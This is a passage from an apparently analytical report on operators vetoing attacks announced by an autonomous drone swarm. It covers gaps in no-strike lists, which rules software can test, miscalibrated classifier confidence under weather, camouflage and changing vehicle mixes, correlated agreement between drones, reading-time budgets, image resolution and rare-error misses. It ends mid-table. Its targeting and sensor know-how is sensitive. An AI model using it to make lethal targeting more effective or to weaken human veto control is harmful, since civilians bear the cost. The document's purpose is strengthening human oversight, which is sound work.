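A no-strike list records sites and other entities that a force must not attack unless they lose their protection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide sites into two categories. The more sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, refugee camps and dams. The other includes homes, markets and most power stations. Each entry gives at least the site's identity, type and position, and how staff obtained the position.

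Many protected places may be missing from the no-strike list. Staff can begin a list by searching a military database for a core set of site types, but that set excludes ordinary homes, so a list that stopped there would omit the block of flats. If no target list or search area sets the priorities, staff work through cities from the national capital down to the smallest places. The first edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), warned that commands could not count on equally detailed records for countries outside the intelligence priorities. Entries can also have the wrong coordinates or be out of date. A drone in flight may have only the copy that staff loaded before launch.

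Analysts can compensate for these gaps by searching images for buildings that are not on the list. They may ignore a structure only if it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a building with no roof. A building that nobody has information about therefore counts as a possible home.

A simple automated search takes the truck's estimated position, checks a database for protected sites within a set distance, and reports a pass if it finds none. It reports a pass if analysts surveyed the area and found nothing to protect, but also if nobody surveyed the area, if a clinic's recorded position is 300 metres off, or if the clinic opened last week and isn't in the database yet.

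A better check would have a third possible result, so that it could report "no listed site within 100 m, area surveyed 9 days ago" in one place and "area never surveyed" in another. The software would need a separate record of where analysts had looked, because a list of protected sites does not show where they searched and found none.

### Which rules software can test

Some rules of engagement are easy to automate, such as the limits on place, time and object type covered by "Rules check passed". Each test compares one value with another, so it is quick and consistent, but its result can be wrong if either value is wrong.

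Other rules need interpretation. Hostile intent concerns what someone is about to do, so programmers would have to substitute something measurable, such as a vehicle approaching friendly troops at more than 40 km/h. A family fleeing the fighting could meet that condition. Recognising surrender means noticing a gesture and understanding it in context, which a list of sites or boundaries can't help with.

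A person has to judge whether a site is dual-use, meaning that it serves both military and civilian purposes, before staff can record this in the site's database entry. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, commanders use current intelligence to decide what a site's main function is and whether it has lost its protection. A dual-use target then requires a Level 5 estimate, which counts everyone inside as a civilian unless intelligence shows otherwise. If software finds no dual-use remark and concludes that the target is purely military, it may skip the Level 5 estimate for a site that nobody has assessed.

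Human shields are civilians whose presence around a target hinders an attack. The Joint Chiefs leave volunteers out of the casualty estimate but include people whom the enemy forced or tricked into being there. A camera is unlikely to distinguish the two groups. When their status is unknown, analysts must treat them as protected, and designers could give the software the same default.

Forces may attack a site that is still on the no-strike list if intelligence confirms its military use and the attack is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from it. A simple list check would block such attacks, so designers might add an override, and "passed" could then mean that someone had switched off the check.

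The display could at least list what the software tested separately from what it did not, for example "Area, time, object type: passed. Surrender, dual use: not tested". The operator would then know that nobody had made those judgments for this attack.

### Giving the operator something to contradict

For each field, a designer can show a verdict or the facts behind it.

| Verdict | Facts behind it | What might contradict them |
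|---|---|---|
| "Civilian harm: low" | Building 40 m, danger radius 33 m, occupancy unknown, data 9 days old | A new building closer to the truck |
| "Inside permitted area" | 10 m inside the boundary, location error 12 m, boundary from the 05:30 orders | A landmark in the picture that the map puts outside the area |
| "Rules check passed" | No listed site within 100 m, area surveyed 9 days ago, surrender and dual use not tested | A red crescent on a nearby roof |

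The facts behind a civilian harm estimate are more useful for a veto than a rating of "low", because the operator can compare them with the picture. An operator who sees a new building beside the truck might assume that the "low" rating already accounts for it. If the display gives the nearest building as 40 metres away and the operator sees a closer one, they know the data are wrong. "Occupancy unknown" also prompts the operator to look for signs of people, such as washing on a balcony or lights in the windows.

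Some facts are much harder to check. No operator can verify a 33-metre danger radius in 12 seconds, although they can easily see that 33 is close to 40. The boundary is also hard to check unless the display draws it over the picture. If it does, the operator might notice that the truck is on the wrong side of a river.

The age of the data also needs checking. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want images for an estimate to be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander agrees and intelligence shows no sign of change nearby. Data from 9 days ago would easily meet that standard. The limit may be reasonable for walls and roofs, but it is a poor one for people, who can move into an empty building in an afternoon. The image rule also does not set how often staff must refresh their databases, and strikes have gone wrong because of old records.

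A single label such as "data 9 days old" could therefore mislead. The image of the building might be 9 days old, while the number of people inside came from a regional table of what is normal for such buildings. When the ages or sources differ, the display should list them separately: "Building: satellite image, 9 days old. People inside: regional average, not observed". If someone has watched the building, analysts can use a better figure, but the Joint Chiefs treat it as valid only while the target's identification and the information about people's movements remain current.

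All this takes longer to read than "low", and the doctrine contains no guidance on what an operator could use in 12 seconds. If there is room for only one fact beside each verdict, the best candidate is the one that could most easily overturn it. For the truck, that might be the 7-metre margin on civilian harm. For the rules check in an unsurveyed village, it would be the missing survey.

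## What a classifier's confidence score tells the operator

The collateral damage estimate and the rules check both depend on the target being correctly identified. The invented display gives that identity in one line, "Military truck 95%". The score equals the probability that the object is a military truck only under conditions that often fail in a war zone, though an operator would naturally read it as a 95% chance.

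### From picture to percentage

A detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a label and a score. To choose the label, a neural network computes a raw number for every label on a fixed list. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe the usual next step, a function called softmax, which turns the raw numbers into shares that add up to 100%:

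share of a label = e^(its raw number) ÷ (sum of e^(raw number) over all the labels)

The display shows the label with the largest share and gives that share as the confidence score. The list in this illustration has only three labels.

| Label | Raw number | Share | Share after halving the raw numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military truck | 6 | 95% | 77% |
| Civilian lorry | 3 | 5% | 17% |
| Bus | 1 | under 1% | 6% |

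Training rewards the network for giving the correct label a high score, so labels with higher scores are usually right more often. But the score isn't calculated from how often such labels are right, and it may not match that rate. Some newer detectors look for whatever a user types in, and their scores also depend on the wording. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) reports that the same object can score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another.

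Softmax also divides 100% among only the labels on the list. If those are military truck, civilian lorry and bus, their shares still add up to 100% when the object is a tractor or an ambulance.

The score applies only to the object in the box. If that object is a truck, the score doesn't measure the chance that someone is standing behind it. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that object detectors give no probability that a region is empty. An operator who sees one box therefore can't tell from its score how likely the detector is to have missed a person.

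### Measuring and repairing calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match its accuracy, so that labels with a score of 95% are right 95 times in 100. Formally, for every score p:

P(label is right | score = p) = p

Testers check this on labelled images that they kept out of the training. They sort the predictions into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its labels that were right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against score, and a calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

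ECE = sum over all bins of (predictions in the bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy − average score|

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions. For 600 of them, the average score is 95%, but only 84% are right. For the other 400, the average score is 70%, and 68% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points. This average understates the 11-point error among the high scores, which are the ones likely to lead to an attack.

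The ECE also depends on how testers draw the bins and is sensitive to small test sets, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* A low ECE doesn't show that a classifier can tell objects apart. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Accuracy* that a model can be calibrated while giving every input the same score. If half the vehicles in a test are military, software that gave each vehicle a 50% chance of being military would have an ECE of zero but would be useless for choosing targets.

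Guo and colleagues found that neural networks in 2017 were more accurate than older ones but also overconfident. They attribute the overconfidence to training that continues after a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, since raising the scores can still improve its results on those images. To correct this, they recommend temperature scaling, which divides every raw number by a single constant that engineers choose using labelled images. In the illustration, dividing by 2 lowers the score from 95% to 77% and leaves the label unchanged. Another method, histogram binning, replaces each score with the accuracy that testers observed in its bin, so the 95% labels in the ECE example would show 84%.

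These repairs assume that the classifier will go on to see images like those that engineers used for the repair.

### Weather, terrain, camouflage and decoys

Lehmann and colleagues tested that assumption with 16 image-recognition models on four sets of images, mostly views from above, to which they added simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. On clean images, the models averaged 84% accuracy with an ECE of about 0.04. Cloud at the third of five severity levels cut accuracy to 34% and raised the ECE above 0.2 for all but one model, and almost all the models became overconfident. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not help. For the models pretrained on satellite and aerial images, the average ECE under that cloud was 0.400 without scaling and 0.403 with it. Motion blur did less damage. The cloud was synthetic and the models labelled whole scenes, so these figures can't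 be applied to recognizing trucks, but they show that a correction fitted on clean images can fail when conditions change.

Real changes in conditions leave more room to improve calibration, which is how closely a classifier's confidence scores match how often it is right. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks in which the location, equipment or population differed between training and use. Calibration held up better when they started from a large pretrained model or averaged several models. For single models, adding a few unrelated images to those used to recalibrate the scores also helped. The improvements often came with worse calibration in the original conditions. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that recalibration can make the scores less accurate when conditions change severely.

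*Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) presents a better-calibrated detector, with a calibration error of between 5.5% and 8.7% on three very different sets of images. But an operator can't correct for an unfamiliar place by subtracting a few points from the score, because the score can be too high or too low and, as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains, the error can vary with the type of object, its size and the region.

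Tests on military vehicles have measured accuracy, not calibration. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose model on 289 vehicle images cropped from three videos from Ukraine. The model was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third. They link these differences to video quality. A single accuracy figure for Ukraine would have been badly wrong for at least one of the videos.

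Camouflage has a similar effect. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles. Its mean average precision, a combined measure of finding and labelling objects with a maximum of 100, fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Adding training pictures with computer-generated camouflage raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9. The pictures were mostly close-ups from the ground with easily visible vehicles, and the difficulty was telling similar types apart.

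The danger to an operator depends on whether the classifier's confidence scores fall when its accuracy does. If they do, the drone will announce fewer attacks, but if they stay high, it will announce more wrong ones at the same 95% confidence. The tests by Alblas and colleagues and by Stein and colleagues don't show which would happen.

Decoys are harder still because they are built to look like real targets. None of these studies tested decoys, but *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) finds that measures of a model's uncertainty can fail when an unknown object closely resembles a known class. A plywood decoy could therefore score 95% as an army truck, and so could a farmer's truck of the same make.

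Engineers could set a separate score threshold for each condition, but this can produce many false alarms. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) aimed for a road-scene detector that missed at most 20% of objects. With a threshold set on clear days, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate night thresholds reduced misses to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Their approach also requires knowing the weather at the time, and their camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

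### How the mix of vehicles changes the meaning of 95%

Even if the picture quality never changed, a calibrated score would be right only for a particular mix of vehicles. Suppose testers calibrated the classifier on a set in which half the vehicles were military trucks and half were civilian. A score of 95% then means odds of 19 to 1 that the vehicle is military. In an area with a different mix:

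odds in the area = odds from the score × (military-to-civilian odds in the area ÷ the same odds in the test set)

The test set's odds were 1 to 1, so only the area's odds matter here.

| Share of such vehicles that are military | Odds that a vehicle scoring 95% is military | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 171 to 1 | over 99% |
| 1 in 2 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 19 to 9 | about 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 19 to 99 | about 16% |

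Counting vehicles gives the same result. Odds of 19 to 1 in an evenly mixed test set mean that military trucks got this score 19 times as often as civilian vehicles, for example 38% of the military trucks and 2% of the civilian vehicles. At those rates, in an area with 100 military trucks and 9,900 civilian vehicles, 38 military trucks and 198 civilian vehicles would get this score. Only about 16% of those 236 vehicles are military.

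The calculation assumes that the vehicles look the same in both settings, and therefore that 38% of the military trucks and 2% of the civilian vehicles still score 95%. If many local farmers drive former army lorries, the true figure will be below 16%. In practice, the mix of vehicles and their appearance often change together. In every task in Roschewitz and colleagues' study where the share of each class changed, something else also changed, such as the place or the equipment.

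Software could make this correction before displaying the score, but someone would have to supply the share of vehicles that are military. If staff knew only that this share was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the corrected score could be anywhere from 16% to 68%. A commander can also change the share. Restricting the swarm to areas without civilians, as Boulanin and colleagues propose, removes the civilian vehicles that it could mistake for targets.

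The mix of military and civilian vehicles can also change during a mission. Suppose an area starts with 100 military trucks and 900 civilian vehicles, and the swarm destroys 90 of the trucks and no civilian vehicles. Then only 10 of the remaining 910 vehicles are military, and the probability that a vehicle scored at 95% is military has dropped from 68% to about 17%. The operator would still see "95%" on the announcement.

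### When several drones agree

Several drones in a swarm could look at the same truck, and the display might then read "Confirmed by 3 drones". If their errors were independent, this would be strong evidence. Each score of 95% would multiply the odds that the truck is military by 19, so three would multiply them by 6,859. Even where only 1 vehicle in 100 is military, the probability would rise from 16% with one drone to almost 99% with three.

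But drones in a swarm will often run the same model and may view the truck from the same side. A feature that makes a civilian lorry look military to one drone, such as green paint, will probably mislead the others too. Suppose that 2% of civilian vehicles score 95% with any given drone, and that half of those score 95% with all three. Then 1% of civilian vehicles get three high scores. At most 38% of military trucks can get three, because only 38% get a high score from any given drone. Three matching scores multiply the odds by no more than 38, so the probability that a truck in the same area is military is at most 28%.

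In the nearest experiment, Lehmann and colleagues averaged five classifiers that shared an encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features. Averaging improved calibration a little under moderate cloud, but large errors remained, and for one model it made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. Roschewitz and colleagues had more success averaging models. But even very different models can't recover what the image doesn't contain, such as a red cross on the far side of the vehicle.

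Agreement between drones is stronger evidence when they view the target from different angles or use different kinds of sensor. "3 drones, same model, all from the south" and "2 drones, from the south and east, one thermal camera" would both shorten to "confirmed", although the second gives better grounds for confidence. If twenty drones examined the truck and only three gave it a high score, the display should also show the seventeen that did not.

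### What an operator can add to the score

A field is useful for a veto only if some reading of it would change the decision. Which readings do so depends on how a force weighs the two kinds of error. Let λ be the number of needless vetoes that it would accept to prevent one wrong strike, and w the probability that an engagement is wrong. Letting the attack proceed has an expected cost of λ × w, and vetoing it costs 1 − w, so the operator should veto when

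w ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + λ)

Taylor and colleagues use a rule of the same form to decide which of a detector's boxes to keep, where λ is the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed object.

Suppose λ is 9, so letting one wrong attack proceed is as bad as nine needless vetoes, and the operator should veto when the chance of error is 10% or more. In the hypothetical set of 1,000 announcements, 50 are wrong. An operator who knew nothing else would put the chance of error at 5% and should let them all proceed, which is as bad as 50 × 9 = 450 needless vetoes. Now suppose one field flags 100 announcements, of which 30 are wrong, leaving 20 wrong ones among the other 900. If the operator vetoes only the flagged attacks, 70 of those vetoes are needless and the 20 wrong attacks that proceed count as another 180, for a total of 250, which is 200 fewer than without the field.

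Suppose instead that a field flags 400 announcements, of which 32 are wrong, and that 18 of the other 600 are also wrong. The chance of error is 8% for flagged announcements and 3% for the rest. Both are below the 10% threshold, so the field doesn't help the operator decide, even though it carries real information about the target. It may also do harm, because it takes time to read.

Designers can't always test fields one at a time. "Building 40 m" and "danger radius 45 m" might not change a decision separately, but together they show that the building is inside the danger radius.

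An operator who sees only the score can base a veto only on the score. For any given score there is some chance that the engagement is wrong, and the best policy is to veto whenever that chance reaches the limit. If the chance falls as the score rises, this means vetoing everything below a fixed score. Software can do that faster and without lapses, so the operator's decisions can at best match the software's. If the relation between score and error is more complicated, software can follow a more complicated rule.

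The right confidence threshold differs from case to case, since a mistake next to a block of flats is worse than one in an empty field. Operators can allow for the flats only if they know about them. To veto usefully, they need information that the classifier lacked or did not use. This could be a report that the army left the village yesterday, a building outside the cropped image, or a child's bicycle strapped to the truck that is in the picture but not covered by the classifier's labels.

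Software can narrow this gap. Taylor and colleagues go beyond a simple threshold on the score and use 68 features to estimate whether a detection is real, including the object's position, overlapping boxes and the strongest alternative label. An operator who spots an odd overlap between two boxes may only be repeating a check that such software already makes.

### Whether the score directs attention

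Defenders of the score can reply that it is meant to direct attention, so that the operator glances at the 99% cases and studies the 91% ones. This argument is good when low scores mark the errors and the operator has something else to study, such as the picture. Directing attention is also useful with a swarm, because several announcements may arrive at once and someone has to decide which to read first.

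Lehmann and colleagues tested whether low confidence scores identify errors by setting aside the 10% of images with the lowest scores and measuring accuracy on the rest. Accuracy rose on clean images, but the gain shrank towards zero as cloud or noise got worse, and for a few models it turned slightly negative. Under such conditions many errors had high scores, so an operator who used the scores to choose which cases to study would have skipped them.

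Scores are also less useful for ranking attacks in an engagement announcement. If the drone announces attacks only on objects that score above 90%, the operator sees only scores between 90% and 100%, and small calibration errors can easily reverse their order. A high score could also draw attention away from a problem it doesn't measure, such as people near the target. Under management by exception, an attack proceeds unless the operator vetoes it, so the attacks that get the least attention are the most likely to proceed.

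Where scores separate correct classifications from wrong ones well, software could act on them directly. For example, the drone could switch to management by consent, in which it engages only if the operator approves, whenever the score is below 95%.

### Ways to show the uncertainty

The same classifier output can appear on the display in several forms.

| Format | Example | What it gives the operator | Main weakness |
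|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Military truck 95%" | A precise-looking number | Test conditions and mix of vehicles are hidden |
| Band | "Confidence: high" | A word or colour that is quick to read | Hides differences within the band |
| Frequency | "Wrong 3 times in 10 in conditions like these" | An error rate tied to stated conditions | Needs a record of errors in those conditions |
| Rival label | "Military truck, or civilian lorry" | A specific alternative to check in the picture | The true label may not be on the list |
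| Warning | "Conditions unlike training" | A reason to distrust the score | Look-alikes may not trigger it |

Showing the operator a confidence band, such as "high", instead of a percentage avoids false precision when nobody knows whether a score of 95% means the classifier is right 95% of the time or 68%. The band's usefulness depends on where designers set its boundaries. If "high" begins at 90% but the force would veto anything below 97%, the band groups cases that need different decisions. If "high" begins at exactly 97%, the band only shows whether the score meets the veto threshold, which the software might as well apply itself.

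To give a frequency, someone has to decide which past cases count as "conditions like these". The example "wrong 3 times in 10" is roughly what 95% means where one vehicle in ten is military. But three errors in only ten past cases would be consistent with a true error rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the display also needs to show the number of cases. The software also has to recognise the current conditions, which Taylor and colleagues' weather estimators failed to do with fog. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) describes the evidence as inconclusive on whether people understand frequencies better than percentages.

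Markus and colleagues compared two ways of showing an AI's confidence, decimals and traffic lights. They asked 104 people to match customers' emails with prepared replies, which the AI had ranked. In one case, the AI's first two suggestions scored 0.50 and 0.24, and the lights showed yellow and red. With decimals, 51 of 53 people chose correctly, compared with 43 of 51 with lights. In another case, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. This time, 45 of 51 people chose correctly with lights, compared with 35 of 53 with decimals. The researchers suggest that two equal lights led people to treat both replies as possible. The result rests on a couple of emails, which may also have differed in difficulty, and the task was nothing like a strike. Still, it suggests that a format's effect depends on how it presents the closest alternative.

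Showing a rival label, as in "military truck, or civilian lorry", prompts the operator to look for details that separate the two, such as a company name on the door, which the classifier may have ignored. A statistical method called conformal prediction can build such lists with a guarantee that they include the true label, for example, 95 times in 100. As *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) explains, the guarantee assumes that new cases are exchangeable with those used for calibration, meaning roughly that both come from the same mix in no particular order. Using the classifier in a new area would often break that assumption. The order of the labels also needs correcting for the local mix, because where only 1 vehicle in 100 is military, "civilian lorry" should probably come first.

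A "conditions unlike training" warning is meant to show when the confidence score is no longer reliable. A low score alone is a poor trigger for this warning. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of methods for unfamiliar inputs, reports that low-score thresholds were not enough to recognise unknown objects. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a test of models trained on city streets, using real road obstacles absent from their training. Models with ordinary confidence scores classified 63% to 77% of the obstacle pixels as safe to drive over. A model that scored similarity to learned classes made the same error on 56% of the pixels, or 35% when it had only three classes to choose from.

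Lehmann and colleagues suggest instead triggering the warning based on how far the network's internal representation of an image is from those of the training images. That might catch fog or a strange landscape, but it would probably miss a good decoy, which closely resembles the training images. In thick fog, the warning might appear on every announcement, so it couldn't help the operator choose between them. It would still give a commander a reason to make the whole swarm wait for approval until the fog cleared.

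## What a person can see and read in a few seconds

The operator has 12 seconds in total, and every extra fact, warning or alternative label takes time to read. Looking at the picture, delay on the radio link and switching from an earlier task also use up part of that time. Laboratory studies give fairly good figures for reading and looking, but the figures for the other steps are much rougher.

### Recognising a scene at a glance

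People grasp the gist of a picture, roughly what kind of scene or object it shows, in a fraction of a second. *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996) describes an experiment in which participants saw unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds each and responded only to those containing an animal. Like an operator with a veto button, they could only act or do nothing. They were right about 94% of the time and typically responded in less than half a second. Their brain activity began to differ between photographs with and without an animal about 150 milliseconds after the photograph appeared.

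In *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture* (2013), Potter, Wyble and colleagues showed viewers a stream of six or twelve photographs, each for between 13 and 80 milliseconds. Viewers reported whether one of the photographs matched a short description such as "smiling couple". They did better than chance at every speed, even when they read the description only after the stream had ended. Each of the two experiments had 32 participants, aged 18 to 35.

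The results at the highest speeds are in doubt because each photograph may not fully erase the one before it from the visual system. When other researchers surrounded the target with patterns of coloured lines, which erase it better, viewers succeeded at 53 milliseconds but not at 13 or 27. An operator has several seconds, so the dispute matters little here.

In the same experiments, participants often remembered the gist of a picture but little of its detail, knowing that they had seen a campfire, for example, but not which one. After a stream that contained the target, they saw two photographs that both fitted the description and tried to choose the one that had appeared. In the six-picture experiment, people who had correctly reported the target chose the right photograph 73% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Each picture had appeared for less than a tenth of a second, and an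 operator would retain more from a steady picture.

The gist of a scene alone could catch some wrong engagements, since a crowded market looks nothing like an empty field. It is much less useful when the scene looks right but a detail makes the attack wrong, such as a red crescent on the truck's side or a person in its shadow. The participants also knew what they were looking for, or learned it moments later, whereas an operator is looking for anything that would make the attack wrong, which could take many forms.

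People usually have to move their eyes to find a detail. Potter and colleagues note that the eyes settle on a new point three or four times a second.

### Dividing up the 12 seconds

Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, or about four a second, according to *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), an analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. At that rate, the four lines of text on the invented display, 12 words counting "95%" as one, would take about 3 seconds to read.

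That rate is for continuous prose, so it is only a rough guide. An operator who has seen "Rules check passed" many times may recognize it at a glance. Numbers the operator must compare, such as a distance and a danger radius, probably take longer to read than ordinary words.

The next table divides the window for two operators, one already watching the drone that makes the announcement and the other busy with a different drone. The delays are assumptions, not measurements from a real swarm, and a satellite link or a difficult second task could easily make them longer.

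| Step | Already watching this drone | Busy with another drone |
|---|---|---|
| The announcement travels to the operator | 0.3 s | 1 s |
| The operator notices the alert and looks at it | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| The operator finds the target on the screen and recalls the mission | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| The operator decides and presses the button | 0.7 s | 1 s |
| The veto travels back and the drone breaks off | 0.5 s | 1 s |
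| Time left for reading and looking | 9.5 s | 5 s |

After reading the 12 words, the watching operator has 6.5 seconds left to look at the picture, enough for roughly 20 to 26 fixations, while the busy operator has 2 seconds, enough for six to eight.

Neither operator has time to read the fuller display, which gives the facts behind each verdict. The facts on location, rules and civilian harm take 44 words, and the classifier's label brings the total to 47, which would take almost 12 seconds to read. There is barely time for even one extra fact. If "Building 40 m, danger radius 33 m" replaced "Civilian harm: low", the busy operator would read 16 words in 4 seconds and have 1 second left for the picture. If the display showed both, the operator would have about a fifth of a second for the picture.

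Flashing words one after another in the same place could save reading time, but it seems poorly suited to a decision that depends on comparing two numbers, because an operator could not glance back at a number they had missed. *Perceptual and Cognitive Factors Imposing “Speed Limits” on Reading Rate* describes earlier work in which people shown text this way read and recalled it well at 12 words a second, three times the normal speed. It also notes a concern that such speeds harm comprehension.

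Extending the window from 12 to 17 seconds would double the busy operator's time for reading and looking, from 5 seconds to 10, because the delays would still take 7 seconds.

But simultaneous announcements leave less time to look at the pictures. Suppose two drones announce attacks at the same moment and the operator is already watching. By the time the operator has read the first announcement, looked at its picture for 2 seconds and made a decision, 7 seconds have passed. Moving to the second announcement, reading it, deciding and sending a veto takes another 4.7 seconds. That leaves 0.3 seconds to look at the second picture, enough for about one fixation.

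### How much detail the picture contains

More time does not help if the detail is missing from the image. The Johnson criteria are the traditional way to estimate what an observer can make out. John Johnson, a US Army scientist, developed them in the 1950s by showing volunteers scale models of targets through night-vision equipment. He measured detail in line pairs, where each pair is one dark stripe and one light stripe. The more line pairs an observer could distinguish across a target's narrowest dimension, the more they could tell about the target.

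A digital image needs at least two pixels for each line pair. The thresholds below give an observer a 50% chance of success.

| Task | What the observer can tell | Line pairs | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something is there | 1.0 | 2 |
| Orientation | Which way it lies | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Recognition | Its type, such as a truck or a tank | 4.0 | 8 |
| Identification | The particular model | 6.4 | 12.8 |

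If each pixel covers 20 cm of ground, a truck 2.5 metres across spans 12.5 pixels, or 6.25 line pairs. That is just below the identification threshold. Engineers estimate the chance of success at other levels of detail with a curve:

P = r^E ÷ (1 + r^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7r

Here r is the number of line pairs across the target divided by the threshold for the task. For recognition, r is 6.25 ÷ 4.0, or about 1.56, which gives an 84% chance of recognizing the vehicle as a truck. For identification, r is about 0.98, which gives a 48% chance of naming the model. A 90% chance of naming it would require 1.75 times the threshold, or 11.2 line pairs, with pixels of about 11 cm.

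These percentages are less exact than they look. A later version of the criteria uses the geometric mean of the target's two dimensions instead of the narrowest dimension, and sets the identification threshold at 6.0 line pairs. If the truck is 7 metres long and the drone sees it from above, the mean is about 4.2 metres, or 10.5 line pairs, and the same curve gives a 90% chance of identification instead of 48%.

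*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, Sandia National Laboratories, 2015) concludes that the original criteria do not accurately reflect current research. Newer models also account for weather, the contents of the scene and where the object is in it. The report adds that researchers have done little to test how much observers differ. The criteria are still useful for ruling out images that are too small, since an operator is unlikely to recognise something that covers two pixels.

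Identification in Johnson's sense also falls well short of the military standard of positive identification, because a truck's model doesn't show whether it belongs to an army or a farmer. The details that would show this are often smaller than the truck, and so harder to see.

| Detail at 20 cm per pixel | Size | Line pairs | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person seen from above | 0.5 m | 1.25 | The operator may notice something but probably can't tell that it is a person |
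| A red cross on the roof | 1 m | 2.5 | The operator may make out the shape, especially if the colour is clear |
| A letter in a company's name | 0.3 m | 0.75 | Unreadable |

Miller and Wiltse report in *Resolution requirements for alphanumeric readability* (2003) that people need about 2.8 line pairs across a block letter or numeral to read it correctly 90% of the time. For letters 30 cm across, each pixel could cover no more than about 5 cm. An image could therefore be sharp enough for the operator to confirm that the target is a truck, but too coarse to show the company name that would make them veto the attack. Enlarging the crop on the screen would make it easier to see but would not add detail.

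### What a cropped still leaves out

Suppose the software sends a square crop, 400 pixels wide, with the truck in the centre. At 20 cm per pixel it covers 80 metres, so the building 40 metres away begins at the edge. To give the operator an even chance of recognising a person half a metre across, each pixel could cover at most 6.25 cm. The crop would then be 25 metres wide and would leave out everything more than 12.5 metres to either side of the truck.

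An image with both the wide view and the finer detail would need 1,280 pixels on each side, about ten times as many pixels in total. It would fit on an ordinary monitor, but the drone has to capture it and send it by radio. Twenty drones sending such images over a jammed network might add seconds to the delay.

The operator also has to search the wider view. Sharp vision covers about two degrees, or roughly 2 cm on a screen 60 cm away. A 20 cm square image contains about 100 patches of that size, and looking at each once would take 25 to 33 seconds. People don't search so methodically, because a bright or oddly shaped object can catch their attention from the edge of vision. But a person standing still in a shadow might not stand out, and the busy operator has time for only six to eight fixations.

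It might help to show parts of a large image in quick succession, so that the eyes can stay still. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream improves search* describes an earlier experiment that compared this with showing the whole image for the same total time. People detected more targets when shown the parts, but they were only looking for vowels among other letters. Splitting the scene would also make it harder to judge how far the truck is from the building.

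A more modest option is to show a close crop beside a small wide view, with the truck and the nearest building marked on both. The close crop would show the truck's markings and any people near it, and the wide view would show whether the truck was in a village or a field. In 2 seconds, the operator could probably get the gist of both views and inspect one or two details.

A still image also can't show whether a person is walking towards the truck or away from it, whether passengers are getting out, or whether a convoy is stopping to surrender. A 3-second clip could show these things. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 4 metres in that time, or 21 pixels at 20 cm per pixel, and that movement might reveal a figure that would be only a speck in a still.

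Watching the clip at normal speed takes 3 seconds, more than the busy operator has left after reading the text. Playing it three times as fast would reduce this to 1 second but make it harder to tell what people were doing. Two stills taken 3 seconds apart might be a reasonable compromise, because they would show that something had moved, if not how. None of the laboratory studies here compared stills with clips or wide views for a decision to stop an attack, so these estimates of viewing time don't show which would help the operator most.

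Unlike a recording made before the announcement, live video gains detail as the drone approaches. If the drone flies straight at the truck with a fixed lens, the truck would span 12.5 line pairs instead of 6.25 by the halfway point, and the estimated chance of identifying its model would rise from 48% to 94%. A still taken at the announcement is therefore the least detailed view of the whole approach. Live video would also show someone who walked up to the truck after the announcement. But the clearest images arrive when the operator has the least time to act on them, and a camera that shows more detail of the truck shows less of its surroundings.

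### Why people miss rare errors

An operator with enough time and a clear enough picture may still miss a problem because problems are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It takes its modern form from *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), in which people looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects, with no machine suggesting an answer. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1 in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

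Many later experiments have repeated the finding. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from non-targets, measured by d′, did not reliably change. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data.

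Letting an attack proceed is the equivalent of answering "absent" in the 2005 experiment. Suppose an operator vetoes 80% of the wrong engagements and 10% of the right ones in exercises where half of the announcements are wrong, but in the field only 1 announcement in 100 is wrong. If the operator's threshold for vetoing shifts by as much as the experiment's error rates imply, and their ability to tell wrong engagements from right ones (d′) stays the same, they will veto about 46% of the wrong engagements and 1.3% of the right ones in the field.

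| Per 1,000 announcements, 10 of them wrong | Threshold from the exercises | Threshold after the shift |
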